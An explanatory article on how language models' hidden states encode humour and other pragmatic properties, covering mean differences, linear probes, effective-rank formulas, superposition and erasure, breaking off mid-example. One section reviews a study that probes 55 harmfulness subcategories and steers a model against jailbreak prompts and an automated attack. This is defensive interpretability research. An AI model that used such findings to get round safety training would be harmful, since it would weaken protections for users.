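# How many dimensions language models use to represent humour and other social and pragmatic properties

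## How a language model's hidden states can encode a concept

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text goes on. To do this, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. From those numbers, researchers can often recover things that no single word states, such as that the writer is being polite or that the sentence is a joke. Frequently they need only one direction in the space of these numbers, or a small set of directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, investigate how many directions a property like humour takes up. The answer bears on whether a model has something like a single internal signal for "this is a joke" or a collection of looser cues.

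### From a sentence to a vector

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 768 numbers per token, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Larger models typically use a few thousand. Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per number.

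The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + f_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token after layer $\ell$. The layer's attention part produces $a_{\ell}$, and its feed-forward part produces $f_{\ell}$. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, attention brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, while the feed-forward part works only on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

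*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) uses this pun as an example: "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me." Here "hit" means both "struck" and "occurred to". A literal rewording could end "then I knew why." Both sentences end with a full stop in the same position, so the two full stops have the same vector before the first layer. Some layers later the vectors differ, because attention has added information from "it hit me" in one case and "I knew why" in the other. If the model represents the double meaning, the difference between these two vectors may reflect it. Since attention gathers information from earlier tokens, researchers commonly treat the last token's hidden state as a summary of the whole sentence.

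### From a pair of sentences to a direction

One pair is not enough because the two endings differ in more than the joke, including in their verbs. Researchers usually collect many puns and many literal sentences, average the hidden states of each group at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other to get the mean difference. Random differences between pairs tend to cancel, and whatever the puns have in common remains.

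The example below uses hidden states with three numbers each, and invented values, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The second pun, also from Zangari and Marcuzzo, is about a boat bought because it was "for sail".

| Sentence | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ball pun | (3, 1, 2) | 8 |
| Ball, literal | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Boat pun | (2, 4, 2) | 6 |
| Boat, literal | (0, 3, 1) | 1 |

The puns' hidden states average (2.5, 2.5, 2) and the literal sentences' average (0.5, 2.5, 1), so the mean difference is (2, 0, 1). Its second number is 0 because the decrease of one in the first pair cancels the increase of one in the second. We score a sentence by multiplying each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the mean difference and adding the products. This sum is called the dot product. The ball pun scores 3×2 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 8. Both puns score above 4.5, the midpoint between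 the two groups' average scores, and both literal sentences score below it.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes a concept direction as a vector whose dot product with the hidden state rises as the property becomes more present. All linear combinations of a few such directions form a subspace, whose dimension is the number of linearly independent directions among them.

Averaging cancels only what varies at random, which is a significant weakness when the concept is humour. If a collection of puns contains many jokes of the form "Old … never die", the mean difference will include that template along with anything related to double meanings. Zangari and Marcuzzo found a similar problem in RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Its vectors for puns in a standard collection formed clusters, often one per recurring template, while its vectors for puns and their lightly edited non-pun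 versions were mixed together. After the researchers trained the model on the standard collection to detect puns, its F1 score (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100) was 92.5 on that collection but 64.0 and 65.7 on two collections of edited pairs. These scores come from a retrained model, not a mean difference, but a mean difference is open to the same shortcut.

### The linear representation hypothesis

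The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models encode concepts as directions in their hidden states. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) write the hidden state as $h = \alpha d + \eta$, where $d$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $\eta$ is everything else in the hidden state.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. It distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses is a direction. This is false on present evidence, because several models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which needs two dimensions. In the weak version, only some features need to be directions. Many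 examples support this version, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a feature can be linear and still occupy a subspace of two or more dimensions. They give the days of the week and the months as examples. So the linear representation hypothesis alone does not settle how many dimensions humour should have.

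Lee and colleagues propose testing whether a property is encoded linearly one case at a time, and naming the model, layer, property and data in every claim. One of their examples shows why the definition of the property matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games, then used linear classifiers to read the board from its hidden states. The classifiers were 62 to 75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at predicting whether the stone belonged to the player to move or the opponent. The model encoded the stones linearly by player rather than by colour, so the lower accuracy, which had looked like evidence against a linear encoding, was due to the researchers' choice of labels.

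Saurez and colleagues give an architectural reason why directions can encode concepts in a network with many non-linear steps. Important parts of a transformer (the standard design of language models), including the final step from hidden state to token scores, are linear maps, and any property that passes through a linear map has to lie in a fixed subspace. To test this explanation, they trained a small model on modular division with a non-linear output stage. The model got about 95% of the problems right, while a linear classifier on its hidden states got about 20%. This result makes the explanation plausible, but the theorem is limited because it assumes that a linear map can recover the property, which is in doubt for humour. Lee and colleagues also note that the theoretical results they survey concern the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear encoding in the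 middle of the network. Nobody has yet explained this difference.

### Reading, changing and removing

The simplest tool after the mean difference is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from a hidden state $h$ while the language model stays fixed. The probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labels.

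*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with mean differences on six datasets. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached 99.5% at its best layer on statements about cities, 93.4% on sarcasm and 77.0% on hate speech. The mean difference, with the midpoint rule from the table above, reached 97.9%, 87.2% and 70.7%. The gap was 1.6 points for cities and about 6 points for each of the two social properties.

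The mean difference and the probe's weights differ partly because they serve different purposes. The mean difference describes how the hidden state moves when a property appears, while the probe's weights give a way to measure that property without also picking up related ones. Suppose that joking moves a two-number hidden state by (1, 1) and that informal wording moves it by (1, 0). If the jokes and the non-jokes are equally informal, the mean difference is (1, 1), and a score along it also rises for informal sentences that contain no joke. A probe trained on sentences of varying informality can learn the weights (0, 1), which respond to joking and ignore informality. Both vectors are correct, but Yao and colleagues show that the hypothesis itself does not justify treating them as the same object.

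A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about a concept, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effect on the model's output.

Steering means adding a concept direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the hidden states $h$ while the model runs ($h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$), and checking whether the output changes. It sometimes works very well, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it "often brittle and unreliable", and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions, as one possible cause, that directions can change from layer to layer and between languages. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found that the components where a behaviour is most visible need not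 be the ones where intervention has the most effect.

Ablation instead deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction or in a subspace. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes one direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. Removing it while a model classified film reviews reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. Removing it only at the commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, so the model had been storing a summary of the sentiment at punctuation marks, much as the full stop in the ball pun might hold a summary of the joke. About a quarter of the above-chance accuracy remained after the full removal, so this direction did not carry all the information the model could use.

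These methods all start from a property named in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled text. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model; when researchers strengthened it, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Counting the humour features in such a dictionary could give too high a number, because an autoencoder can split one feature of the model into several, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They also cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

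### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model surely needs to represent more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the idea, bases it on the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

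Concepts can interfere with one another when a model represents more of them than it has dimensions. For example, five concepts can be assigned directions of length one in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.31 each, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right one. If two concepts are present and a third lies between them, the third gets 0.31 from each, or 0.62 in total, and passes the threshold though it is absent. The two that are present score only 0.19 each, because their directions point largely away from each other, so both go undetected.

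Superposition works when few concepts are present at a time. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if a model stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active in any one text, then a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to read all of them within a given error, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the number of stored features, but roughly quadruples when the number active at once doubles. The proof shows what is possible, not what training produces. Still, it shows that a concept can take up one dimension without having that dimension to itself, so deleting the direction may damage other concepts that overlap with it.

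### What makes a property pragmatic

Linguists call a property pragmatic when it concerns what a speaker is doing with words in context, beyond their literal meaning. Examples include joking, being polite and asking rhetorical questions. "Nice work" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on what happened just before. Verb tense depends less on context, so two annotators will rarely disagree that "walked" is a past form.

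Whether something is funny also depends on the audience. *Jokes Aside* (2026) describes earlier work that represented a person's sense of humour as the average of the vectors for words they found funny, and in which preferences differed between demographic groups. In *ManzaiSet* (2025), a dataset of people watching Japanese comedy duos, 207 viewers heard the same performances, and wordplay drew an audible reaction within three seconds in 46.7% of cases. Silent amusement counted as no reaction, so this figure does not measure how many viewers found the wordplay funny, but it does show that one audience's laughter would be a poor yes-or-no label for humour.

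Funniness also comes in degrees. Participants in *A funny companion* (2025) gave humorous items an average rating of 3.33 and control items 1.54, with standard deviations of 1.32 and 0.89, so the two sets of ratings overlap considerably. To calculate a mean difference, a researcher has to divide this scale into two groups, and the choice of cutoff affects the resulting direction. The people who label the items therefore partly decide what "humour" means in the model.

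### Four ways to ask "how many dimensions?"

"How many dimensions does humour have?" can mean four different things, and the answers can differ even for the same model's hidden states on the same sentences, such as a thousand puns and their literal rewordings.

- Asked of a set of vectors, such as the thousand differences between pun and rewording, the question is how many directions they spread over, and researchers express this as an effective rank, for which there are several formulas.
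- Asked of a probe, it is how few dimensions a linear probe can work from and still predict the property about as well as from the whole hidden state (the probe dimension).
- Asked of a removal, it is how many dimensions a researcher must delete before no linear probe does better than guessing (the erasure dimension).
- Asked of behaviour, it is how few dimensions a researcher must change to get most of the effect on the output that changing the whole hidden state would have (the intervention dimension).

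## Measuring the effective rank of a set of vectors

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of linearly independent vectors in it. Rank is of little use for measured data, because small random variations keep each vector from being an exact combination of the others. For example, a thousand vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, each the difference between a pun and its literal rewording, will almost always have rank 1,000. An effective rank gives these variations little or no weight. Different formulas for effective rank can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more on the same vectors.

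### Singular values

Every formula below uses the singular values of the set. For any unit vector in the hidden-state space, we can sum its squared dot products with the vectors in the set. The first singular direction is the unit vector with the largest sum, and the first singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the square root of that sum. The second singular value comes from the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to the first, the third from the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to both, and so on. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so each square is the part of that total that lies along one singular direction.

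For the two sentence pairs in the earlier table, subtracting the literal sentence's vector from the pun's gives (2, −1, 1) for the ball and (2, 1, 1) for the boat, each with a squared length of 6. The first singular direction lies along the mean difference, (2, 0, 1), and its squared singular value is 10. The second lies along (0, 1, 0), where the two pairs differ, and its squared singular value is 2. The mean difference direction therefore accounts for 83% of the total squared length of 12.

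Some researchers first centre the vectors by subtracting the set's average from each one. In the example, this removes the mean difference and leaves (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Centring a set of concept vectors removes whatever they have in common, which may be the concept itself. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports a case of this. After the average vectors for different questions were centred, their first singular direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, with a cosine (the dot product after scaling both to length one) between 0.04 and 0.12. Steering along this singular direction did not produce the target behaviour.

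### Three formulas

The threshold rank is the smallest number of singular directions that together hold a chosen share $\tau$ of the squared singular values:

$$K_\tau = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2} \ge \tau\right\}$$

For the two pun pairs, the effective rank is 2 at a 95% threshold and 1 at an 80% threshold. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes such cut-offs as simple and often arbitrary.

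The participation ratio needs no cut-off:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

If $D$ of the squared singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$, and adding a very small singular value barely changes it. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues call the participation ratio a soft count of the non-zero singular values. They cite earlier work in which as many leading directions as the participation ratio typically held 70 to 80% of the variance. The participation ratio for the pun pairs is 1.4.

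The third measure dates from 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, treating the results as probabilities, and taking the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so this measure also equals $D$ when there are $D$ equal singular values and no others. For the pun pairs it is 1.9. This is higher than the participation ratio mainly because its formula uses the singular values without squaring them, which gives weak directions much more weight.

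Researchers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. Del Giudice puts squared singular values into the entropy formula, which gives 1.6 for the pun pairs. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model towards a particular language, uses the unsquared values. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values that exceed a fixed fraction of the largest, for example 1%.

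### Activation clouds and intrinsic dimension

The result also depends on which vectors go into the formula. Using one mean difference per kind of humour measures how much those differences vary, while using the hidden states of many ordinary texts, often called the activation cloud, measures the variety of everything those texts contain.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed threshold ranks for the activations of a range of models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions accounted for even 95% of the variance. These low ranks coincided with a few very large values in the hidden states, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet linear probes for inflection, such as tense and plural forms, stayed accurate in nearly all layers. A set of activations with a very low threshold rank can therefore still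 encode many properties in the directions with less variance.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the points lie, which may be curved. The circle of weekdays takes up two linear dimensions, but one coordinate, the angle, is enough to locate a day on it. Methods such as TwoNN estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, the volume around a point grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first.

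Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each text's token vectors separately. It was about 8 for scientific prose and about 10.5 for fiction and opinion. They also estimated a linear dimension of about 60, but only indirectly, from where a correlation peaked. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, tracked the average intrinsic dimension of small neighbourhoods during a model's training and found that a fall in it tended to precede better performance. Neither result shows how many dimensions a single property takes up, because the token vectors of a fiction text may vary along many dimensions even if one direction is enough to separate fiction from everything else.

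### A dominant direction from a shared negative class

To save effort, a researcher may compare many concepts with the same set of neutral texts (the negative class). For instance, puns, satire and irony might each be compared with the same news sentences. This design can produce a dominant direction even when the concepts have nothing in common.

Suppose 55 subconcepts have mean vectors $m_1, \dots, m_{55}$ that are all perpendicular to one another and all of length 1. The negative class has a mean $n$, also of length 1 and perpendicular to all of them. Each mean difference is $d_i = m_i - n$, and the dot product of two different ones is

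$$d_i \cdot d_j = m_i \cdot m_j - m_i \cdot n - n \cdot m_j + n \cdot n = 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1.$$

Each difference has a squared length of 2, so the cosine of any two is 0.5. That similarity comes entirely from $n$, which every difference contains.

Once the differences are scaled to length one, their squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the 55-by-55 table of their cosines, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. The eigenvalue is $1 + 54 \times 0.5 = 28$ for the common direction and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for each of the other 54 directions, for a total of 55.

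| Measure | The 55 differences | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.8 | 54 |
| Entropy-based rank, squared singular values | 14 | 54 |
| Entropy-based rank, unsquared (Roy–Vetterli) | 48 | 54 |
| 95% threshold rank | 50 | 52 |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 55 | 54 |

One direction holds 51% of the total and has a cosine of 0.99 with $-n$. The participation ratio depends mostly on this direction and is about 4. The threshold rank is about 50, because reaching 95% of the total takes another 49 small directions. A researcher could therefore report either number for the same vectors, and the dominant direction would not reflect anything the subconcepts share.

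The same pattern can arise without any concepts. If we draw 56 random groups of equal size from one large set of texts and use one group as the negative class for the other 55, the group means differ only by chance. When the texts vary in many directions, the means' deviations from the overall mean are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the 55 differences from the negative class's mean again have pairwise cosines near 0.5.

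### How noise raises the measured rank

Researchers estimate every concept vector from a limited number of examples. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vector found for a single concept varies with the data and the training of the probe. This variation adds directions to the set of vectors being measured.

Imagine that all 55 subconcepts have exactly the same true difference vector, so that the true rank is 1. Each estimate adds its own random error, and in a space of thousands of dimensions these errors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the true vector. The measured rank then depends on the size of the errors:

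| Squared length of error ÷ squared length of true vector | Participation ratio | Roy–Vetterli rank | 95% threshold rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 11 | 1 |

The first row matches the shared-negative example exactly, so singular values alone cannot distinguish 55 unrelated subconcepts that share one negative class from a single concept measured badly 55 times. Each row needs ten times as many examples per subconcept as the row before it, because the squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples. This kind of noise affects the participation ratio least. The Roy–Vetterli rank is still 11 when the error is only 1% of the signal.

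Too few vectors have the opposite effect. Under simplifying assumptions (centred data, equal lengths and large numbers), Chun and colleagues derive

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

where $P$ is the number of vectors and $Q$ the number of dimensions measured. With 55 vectors, 4,096 dimensions and a true participation ratio of 50, the measured value would be about 26. The researchers correct both errors. For the noise, they measure everything twice and multiply only values from different measurements, so that independent errors average out to zero. A study of concept vectors could do the same by splitting the prompts for each concept into two halves, with separate negative examples for each half.

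An effective rank is not a count of underlying causes, even when the sample is very large. Del Giudice analysed the answers of 617,180 people to a questionnaire that measures 30 narrow traits grouped into five broad ones. The entropy-based rank, calculated from squared singular values, was 17.5. This measure includes every minor source of variation and all the measurement error, whereas psychologists arrive at five by looking for the main groupings.

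### Fifty-five kinds of harmfulness

The design with 55 subconcepts comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions*, in which Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained one linear probe per subcategory on the attention output. Each probe learned to tell the tokens of ten harmful prompts from those of ten ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset, which were the same for every subcategory. Average accuracy on held-out data was about 90%.

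The researchers then placed the 55 weight vectors side by side in a matrix and computed its threshold rank without centring. At $\tau = 0.95$, the rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. They concluded that the harmfulness subspace has a strikingly low rank.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether one direction was enough for each subcategory. For every layer and subcategory, they removed the part of the hidden states along the first probe's weights and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to about 87%. The new probes' weights did not reach rank 1 in any layer at the 95% threshold, but they did in every layer at a threshold of 84%. The researchers take the high accuracy as a sign that each subcategory may have a non-linear representation. A simpler explanation is that more than one linear direction separates harmful from safe prompts.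 The rank of a set of probes does not measure the erasure dimension, which is the number of directions a researcher must remove before probes fail, because all fifty-five probes can find the same direction while other directions that work nearly as well remain unused.

Steering away from the dominant direction, the first singular direction of the weights, nearly eliminated harmful answers to a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), with a small loss of general ability. It also roughly halved the success rate of an automated attack. Removing the direction raised the share of safe answers only from 89% to 91%, and removing all 55 directions had the same effect. Shah and colleagues see this agreement as support for a low rank, but it is weak support, because two interventions that each change only about two answers in a hundred will give similar results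 whatever the rank is. The results for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct were less clear. Its probes reached rank 1 only at lower thresholds, and the automated attack still succeeded every time after steering.

### Could the safe prompts explain the rank?

The worked example does not reproduce this result. Its dominant direction holds 51% of the squared singular values, but matching the harmfulness probes requires at least 95%. For 55 vectors with equal lengths and equal cosines, that means a cosine of about 0.95 instead of 0.5. A shared negative class could still produce the result if the mean of the safe prompts were at least 4.3 times as far from the common centre of the harmful prompts as the mean of a typical harmful subcategory is.

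This is plausible, because the harmful prompts all came from one dataset and the safe prompts from another. Any difference between the datasets in length, format or phrasing affects all 55 comparisons, as does harmfulness itself. The sampling error from the ten safe prompts is also the same in every comparison, so it strengthens the common direction, while the separate errors from the harmful prompts raise the rank. These calculations are for mean differences, and probe weights can behave somewhat differently, but the probes were trained on the same shared contrast.

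Another result in the study suggests that the probes had learned little about their own subcategories. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the dataset's broader harm categories no better than chance on average. A large component common to all the vectors cannot have hidden a grouping, because the clustering method depends only on the distances between vectors. The evidence from the words that triggered the probes most strongly is mixed. Nine of the top ten words for weapons at layer 16 were also in the top ten for data theft at layer 19, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". But data theft and racial hate, both at layer 19, shared none of their top ten words. On harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets, the probes' average accuracy was only 65%.

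There is also evidence that part of the common direction represents harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and steering along it could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shah and colleagues' steering results for Llama also support this interpretation. The 55 probes most likely found largely the same mixture of harmfulness and dataset differences, but the proportions cannot be determined from the rank.

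Centring the weight vectors, which means subtracting their mean from each, would show what remains without their common part. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this with average vectors for different languages before computing singular values. The common part can be large. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between cluster centres in a small language model fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that $K$ centred vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.02 for 55 vectors, so a near-zero average after centring is not evidence that the vectors are unrelated. Centring also cannot show where the common part came from, because it removes that part whether it reflects real harmfulness or dataset differences.

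Well-chosen separate negative classes would help with that. Drawing a fresh set of Alpaca prompts for each subcategory removes only the shared sampling error, since every set still has the same expected mean. A better choice is harmless prompts on the same topic and in the same format. For employment scams, these could be questions about genuine job advertisements, and for weapons, questions about museum pieces. If the dominant direction still appeared, harmfulness would be a much better explanation for it. It would be just as useful to run the reverse test, training probes to tell each of 55 harmless topics from the original ten Alpaca prompts. If the weights of those probes also had rank 1, the rank-1 result for the harmful subcategories would be little evidence about harm.

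If a researcher randomly assigns the 550 harmful prompts to subcategories, retrains the probes and gets the same singular values, then the subcategories contributed nothing to those values. Shuffling the harmful and safe labels as well shows what noise and the training procedure produce on their own. Probes that start from the same initial weights, for example, may still resemble one another after training. The singular values from many such shuffles give a baseline, and only values that clearly exceed it should be counted. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) use theory instead of shuffling, testing the largest eigenvalues one by one against the size expected from noise alone.

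## How many dimensions a linear probe needs, and how many must be removed

For a yes/no label such as "joke" or "not a joke", the probe dimension and the erasure dimension are both 1 whenever a linear probe works. This follows from algebra and would hold for any language model, so neither number is evidence that a model represents humour in a simple way. Both become informative when the label has many values. The erasure dimension is also informative when a researcher wants the removal to hold within subgroups of the data.

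### One weight vector per yes/no label

A linear probe for a yes/no label has one weight vector, $w$. The hidden state $h$ may contain 4,096 numbers, but the probe's prediction depends only on one number computed from them, $w \cdot h$. A new probe given only that number could do exactly as well. The probe dimension is therefore 1 if some linear probe beats guessing and 0 if none does. The same holds for a linear regression that predicts a funniness rating, because it also has one weight vector.

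Suppose a model had twenty separate directions for humour, one for puns, one for satire and so on. A linear probe for "joke" against "not a joke" would add up the positions along all twenty with suitable weights, and a weighted sum of directions is again one direction. Even if the probe were very accurate, it would show only that some direction separates jokes from other sentences. It would not show that humour is one-dimensional in the model, because a probe of this form always uses a single direction.

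With $m$ classes, a linear probe has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can subtract the last class's weight vector from every weight vector without changing any answer. That leaves at most $m-1$ nonzero vectors, so the probe uses at most $m-1$ dimensions. For example, a probe that distinguishes puns, satire and plain text uses at most two.

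The actual number can be lower. A probe for the seven weekdays needs at most six dimensions, but some models arrange the days in a circle, so two are enough. If each day's weight vector points to its place on the circle, the day nearest the activation gets the highest score.

### Grammatical labels in a few dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for such differences in the language models ELMo and BERT. The probes had three tasks on annotated English text: giving each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun"; naming the grammatical relation between two linked words from a list of 45 relations; and finding the word on which a given word depends.

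Their probe used a matrix to reduce the hidden state (768 numbers in BERT and 1,024 in ELMo) to $k$ numbers, and a small neural network to predict the label from those. They trained the two together. Since training cannot adjust $k$ directly, they tried every value from 1 to 32 and then 64, 128 and so on. They reported the smallest $k$ whose accuracy on held-out text was within five percentage points of the best.

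Linear probes needed 4 to 10 dimensions to predict part-of-speech tags, depending on the model and layer. This is far below 44, the most that a linear probe with 45 classes can use. They needed 3 to 6 dimensions to predict grammatical relations, and 11 to 21 to find the word that another word depends on.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the neural network after the matrix was non-linear. Such a classifier can fit many classes into very few dimensions, and can even divide a single line into 45 intervals. Hernandez and Andreas repeated the experiment with linear probes of the same size. At BERT's eighth layer, a linear probe for part of speech reached 91% accuracy from all 768 dimensions and 87% from seven. Accuracy fell by at most four points across both models and all layers tested, so the low dimension counts for part of speech are not mainly due to the non-linear network.

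The five-point tolerance also keeps the numbers low. Accuracy counts every word equally, so a probe can fail on several rare tags and stay within the tolerance. Some of the results also give little information about the model. A probe needed four dimensions to tell four kinds of noun from one another and from all other words, but four is the most a linear probe can need for five classes. The same task for six kinds of verb needed three dimensions, which is below the limit of six.

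A probe can need few directions but many neurons, which are the individual numbers in a hidden state. Hernandez and Andreas switched off BERT's neurons one at a time and could reduce the hidden state to 512 of its 768 neurons without much loss in part-of-speech accuracy. The few directions that carry the tags are therefore spread over many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas did not retrain the probe after each step, so a smaller set of neurons may be enough.

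Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did retrain their probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They selected neurons from all layers of newer models to predict whether a sentence is grammatical, and probes on about ten neurons still worked well. Probes on equally small random sets also did better than chance. Each probe has a single weight vector, so its dimension is one whether that vector has ten non-zero entries or thousands. The number of neurons describes how the vector lies relative to the neuron axes.

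### Principal components before probing

Some researchers reduce the hidden states to their first $k$ principal components, which are the singular directions of the centred hidden states in decreasing order of variance, before training a probe. They then report the smallest $k$ at which the probe is about as accurate as on the full hidden state. This $k$ measures something different from the probe dimension.

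Suppose jokes and other sentences differ only along the direction with the 400th-largest variance. A probe on the first 399 components would do no better than guessing, and a probe on the first 400 would do as well as possible. The reported number would be 400, although the probe uses only one direction. If that direction had the largest variance in another model, the reported number would be 1, because the method measures the direction's rank by variance.

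Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found evidence that many concept directions come late when directions are ranked by variance. They studied 17 models and 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female words or two forms of a verb. They ranked directions by the variance of the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into token scores, and counted down the ranking until the directions covered half the squared length of each concept's mean difference vector. On average, this took directions holding 92.6% of the variance for the concepts, compared with 75.8% for random vectors. The remaining half of a typical concept vector's squared length therefore lay in directions that held about 7% of the variance.

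Subtracting one word's hidden state from that of a similar word cancels what they share, which could automatically remove high-variance parts. To check for this, Acharya and colleagues also took directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, and found the same tendency towards low-variance directions. But by the halfway measure, concept vectors in two small Llama models resembled random vectors, and those in OLMoE-1B-7B lay in higher-variance directions than random vectors.

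Their test with part-of-speech tags shows how much accuracy a probe can lose when it uses only the highest-variance directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe on the top tenth of the directions, about 307 of them, reached 62.8% accuracy, and one on the bottom tenth reached 57.6%. Probes on the full hidden states reached between 78% and 86% in the eight models tested. A researcher who kept only the top 307 might conclude that the 13 tags need more than 307 dimensions, although a linear probe for 13 tags uses at most 12.

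This study uses the variance of the unembedding matrix, whereas principal component analysis normally uses the variance of the hidden states, which may order the directions differently. Acharya and colleagues also computed the mean differences from words in isolation, and they leave open whether the tendency holds for more abstract concepts such as sarcasm. Where a humour direction falls in the order of variance therefore still has to be measured. Reducing the dimensions before probing can still be useful when examples are scarce, as long as researchers don't treat $k$ as the size of the concept.

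### Removing a property one probe at a time

One way to look for the erasure dimension is iterated nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) proposed. We train a linear probe, project out the direction of its weights, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing. A second probe can often still recover the label after the first projection, since several directions may each carry part of it. The number of rounds is not necessarily the number of dimensions that the property occupies.

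A small example shows why this overcounts. Each hidden state in it has two numbers, which average $(1, 1)$ for jokes and $(-1, -1)$ for other sentences. Jokes and other sentences are equally common. Within each group, the two numbers are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 9.

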